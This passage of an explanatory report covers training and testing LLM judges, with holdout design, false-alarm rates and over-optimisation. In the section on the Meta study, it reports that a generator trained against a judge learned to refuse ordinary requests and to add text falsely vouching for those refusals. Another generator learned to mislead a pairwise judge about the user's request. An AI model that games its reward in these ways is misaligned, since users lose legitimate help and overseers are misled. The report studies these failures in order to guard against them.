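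Most of the improvement came on bad critiques that the original model had overrated. The table covers critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the bad critique | Number | Original model rated 0.9 or higher | Trained judge rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 10% | 0% |

This could mean that the judge had simply learned to distrust AI prose. It could also reflect how the dataset was built, since the researchers had picked many of the model-written critiques because earlier judges disagreed about them or rated them highly. To check, they tested the judge on rewritten critiques. The judge kept its advantage over the original model, and its ratings barely changed. Its advantage was less consistent on Mandarin translations, where it did worse than the original model in two of the five splits. The researchers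 suggest that stopping training too early may partly explain this, since longer training also reduced the error on translations in the one split where they tried it.

The rewriting test rules out a judge that memorised particular phrases, but not one that relies on cues that survive rewriting, such as a habit of raising stock objections. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

The training method should carry over to corrections, because a developer could ask a reviewer to rate a sample of drafts and use the same loss. The reassuring result on style carries over less well. In the philosophical data, people wrote 42 of the 100 bad critiques in the table, but ordinary corrections contain almost no bad human writing. Judging by style is therefore a far more reliable shortcut on corrections, and a judge is more likely to learn it. Adding harmful edits to the training data would supply the missing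 examples.

### What to hold out of training

A judge usually does best on outputs similar to those it learned from. A random split of the correction records puts such outputs in the test set, so the test overestimates how well the judge will do next year. The accounting firm in the earlier example could hold out four kinds of data instead.

| Hold out | Example | What a drop in accuracy suggests |
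|---|---|---|
| Later dates | Train on January to September, test on October to December | The judge relies on facts or templates that have changed |
| Other editors | All corrections by two of the ten accountants | The judge has learned individual tastes |
| Other generators | Drafts from a model that is absent from the training data | The judge recognises one model's habits |
| A whole failure mode | Every report with a missing paragraph | The judge finds only the kinds of fault it has seen |

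The evidence is strongest for testing a judge on generators left out of its training. The OpenHands judge trained only on outcomes did worse than random choice on attempts from one of two models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted nine generators into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. On a set of difficult maths problems, the weaker generators solved 17% to 26% and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. They then trained judges on one group's answers and tested them on both groups'. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same generator, and a judge got credit only if it picked the right one when the pair was shown in both orders.

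On the maths problems, every judge trained on the weaker generators' answers was less accurate on the stronger generators' answers. Retraining on the stronger generators' answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The mismatch between training and test data seems to have been the main cause of the drop. The difficulty of spotting strong models' mistakes doesn't fully explain it, because nearly all the judges trained on strong generators did better on strong answers than on weak ones.

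Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, even when the answers came from the same generators. The firm should therefore keep all versions of a report, and preferably all reports for the same client, on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the judge could do well on the test by recognising last month's accounts, without checking this month's.

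To hold out a failure mode, the firm trains a separate copy of the judge without examples of it. The firm can still train the judge it deploys on every failure mode. If a copy trained without examples of missing paragraphs catches few of them, the deployed judge will probably also miss kinds of fault that nobody has recorded yet.

### What to report and what to compare

The firm should report recall separately for each failure mode. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, it needs about 246 confirmed cases of each. Where natural cases are too rare, it should use planted errors.

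A test of the judge should also report the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the judge flags. The judge in the first section's example flagged 10 of 80 sound outputs, a rate of 12.5%. Unlike precision, this rate doesn't change just because faults become rarer. An output should count as sound only if somebody checked it, not just because nobody edited it.

The most important comparison is with a strong general-purpose model that has not been trained on the corrections. If that model does as well, the firm can skip the training. For a fair comparison, it should receive the same accounts, the same instructions and any rubric that the firm derived from its training corrections. Without the rubric, it could do worse only because it lacked the firm's rules.

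The two judges also need thresholds that produce the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the trained judge catches 75% of wrong totals and flags 12.5% of sound reports, while the untrained model catches 60% and flags 5%. Neither is clearly better. If the firm raises the trained judge's threshold until it also flags 5% of sound reports, and it then catches only 55% of wrong totals, the untrained model is the better filter.

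A trained judge can be worth having even if it is slightly less accurate than a general-purpose model. The judge of philosophical arguments was less accurate than Opus 4.8, but it gave each rating in one step instead of reasoning three times, which matters when a firm needs millions of ratings. The firm should repeat the comparison when a stronger general-purpose model comes out, because in Cooper and colleagues' ranking, newer models generally made better judges than older ones from the same company.

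### Why training against a judge is harder than filtering

A judge that filters reports has to catch whatever mistakes the generator happens to make. When a developer uses the judge's score as a reward, training changes the generator to raise that score, including by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Over-optimisation happens when the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give a formula that helps to explain this. If training makes each output more or less likely in proportion to the judge's score, then a small step of training changes real quality by approximately

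change in quality ≈ η × average of (R × A)

R is the score an expert would give an output, A is the judge's score minus its average score for that task, and η depends on the size of the step.

Suppose a generator writes three drafts that an expert would score 8, 5 and 2, and the judge scores them 7, 6 and 2. The judge's average is 5, so A is 2, 1 and −3. The average of R × A is (16 + 5 − 6)/3 = 5, and training improves the generator. Later, the judge can still tell a good draft from a terrible one, but the generator no longer writes terrible ones. The expert would score its new drafts 8, 7 and 6, but the judge scores them 7, 8 and 9. A is now −1, 0 and 1, the average of R × A is about −0.7, and training makes the drafts worse.

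A test on ordinary outputs can't detect this, because over-optimisation depends on outputs that don't exist until training begins.

### What generators learn from different judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta, compares judges by what happens when generators train against them. To control the comparison, the researchers used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human experts. This reference judge scored about 164,000 outputs on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to predict its scores. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained three generators against the smaller judges and had the reference judge score the results.

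The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on ordinary outputs, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training generators against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Over-optimisation |
| The same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Over-optimisation |
| 8 billion, brief reasoning | 79.9 | Over-optimisation |
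| 8 billion, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Over-optimisation |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | High scores from the reference judge |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | High scores from the reference judge |

Agreement was a poor guide to whether training against a judge would lead to over-optimisation. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still led to over-optimisation, while the 4-billion-parameter judge had lower agreement and didn't appear to. Generators trained against the non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges while their scores from the reference judge fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Penalising the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour didn't prevent it either.

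The generators' outputs cast doubt on the reasoning judges' apparent success. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, a small generator trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that falsely vouched for the refusal. The reference judge gave these useless answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern.

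The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared the answers in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the creative-writing part, the same generator scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a judge that compared two answers, the Llama generator learned to mislead it about what the user had asked for, and scored 90.8%. The other generators trained against the scoring judges didn't reach the same level, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

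The successful reasoning judges had learned to copy the reference judge's reasoning, and probably its weaknesses too, so a generator that learned to fool them could also fool the reference judge. A developer who checks a trained generator only with a second language model could be misled in the same way. A person would have noticed the unwarranted refusals after reading a few answers.

### Updating the judge during training

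If a judge becomes less reliable as the generator changes, a developer can collect expert feedback on the new outputs and update the judge. Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model served as the expert, writing detailed feedback and a score for each output. The judges started from the same models as the generators.

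In one version, the expert's feedback changed only the judge's instructions:

1. The researchers turned some of the expert's feedback into a rubric and gave it to the judge.
2. They trained the generator against the judge for 50 steps.
3. The expert scored about 100 new outputs.
4. If its scores hadn't fallen significantly, training continued. If they had, the researchers collected more feedback and wrote a new rubric.

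Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores, which took roughly 100,000 expert judgements. For stories, the rubrics achieved up to 35% of that improvement with about 3,000 judgements, and later rubrics added little to the first. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the judge's original instructions. Over-optimisation was difficult to reverse, so they checked for it often.

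Retraining the judge worked much better. In this version, the judge learned to write the expert's feedback as well as a score, and the researchers updated it at fixed intervals instead of waiting for over-optimisation.

| Task | Expert judgements at the start | New judgements per update | Training steps between updates | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
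| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Research plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Research plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

For stories, reaching the full improvement took about a third of the expert judgements that direct training needed, and reaching 80% of it took as little as a twentieth. For research plans, reaching the full improvement took about a tenth.

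The written feedback was essential. When a judge learned only the expert's scores, from as much data as in the first row of the table, the model trained against it over-optimised within 200 steps after every update. Judges that learned from the feedback without the scores did about as well as those given both. This is a good reason to record why people make corrections, although Ye and Benton didn't test corrected texts. When the feedback went into the judge's instructions, sending the expert selected outputs, such as those on which the judge was least consistent, worked no better than sending random ones.

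The study covers two tasks, with only one or two training runs per method. More seriously, a language model both supplied the feedback and measured the result. The Meta researchers' experience suggests that such a model can give bad outputs high scores, so human readers need to confirm the savings.

### How often to collect fresh corrections

The right interval depends on how fast the generator changes. If the accounting firm uses its judge only to flag faulty reports, it needs fresh corrections mainly when it switches to a new generator. Even then, the firm may be able to continue training the old judge instead of training a new one. When Singh and colleagues continued training three old judges on newer answers, two became about as accurate on those answers as judges trained on them from scratch.

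Training a generator against the judge changes the generator much faster than the accounting firm can collect new corrections. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the smallest successful updates used 1,500 expert judgements every 250 or 500 steps. Meta's runs took around 120 hours for 1,200 steps, and at that speed 250 steps would take about a day. The firm keeps about 1,000 corrections a month, so it would need about six weeks to collect 1,500.

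Those corrections would also cover the wrong outputs, because the firm's staff never see what the generator writes partway through training. The firm would have to pay reviewers to review those outputs. At 10 minutes a section and $60 an hour, 1,500 reviews would cost $15,000 per update. Each check of 100 outputs for over-optimisation would cost $1,000.

In a slower cycle that uses everyday corrections, the firm could train the generator briefly, deploy it if reviewers find that it has improved, and collect corrections for six weeks before updating the judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated a similar cycle, with new preferences on 1,000 requests in each round. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but hadn't disappeared after four rounds, and most methods gained little after the third. Judges trained on the data from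 every round did much better than those trained only on the latest, so the firm should keep its old corrections. Restarting each round from the original generator was also safer than continuing from the previous round's, which often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Wolf and colleagues used very small models and a larger reward model in place of people. Real corrections would be noisier, and the firm's staff would miss some of the new faults, so the firm would still need to audit unedited reports in every round.
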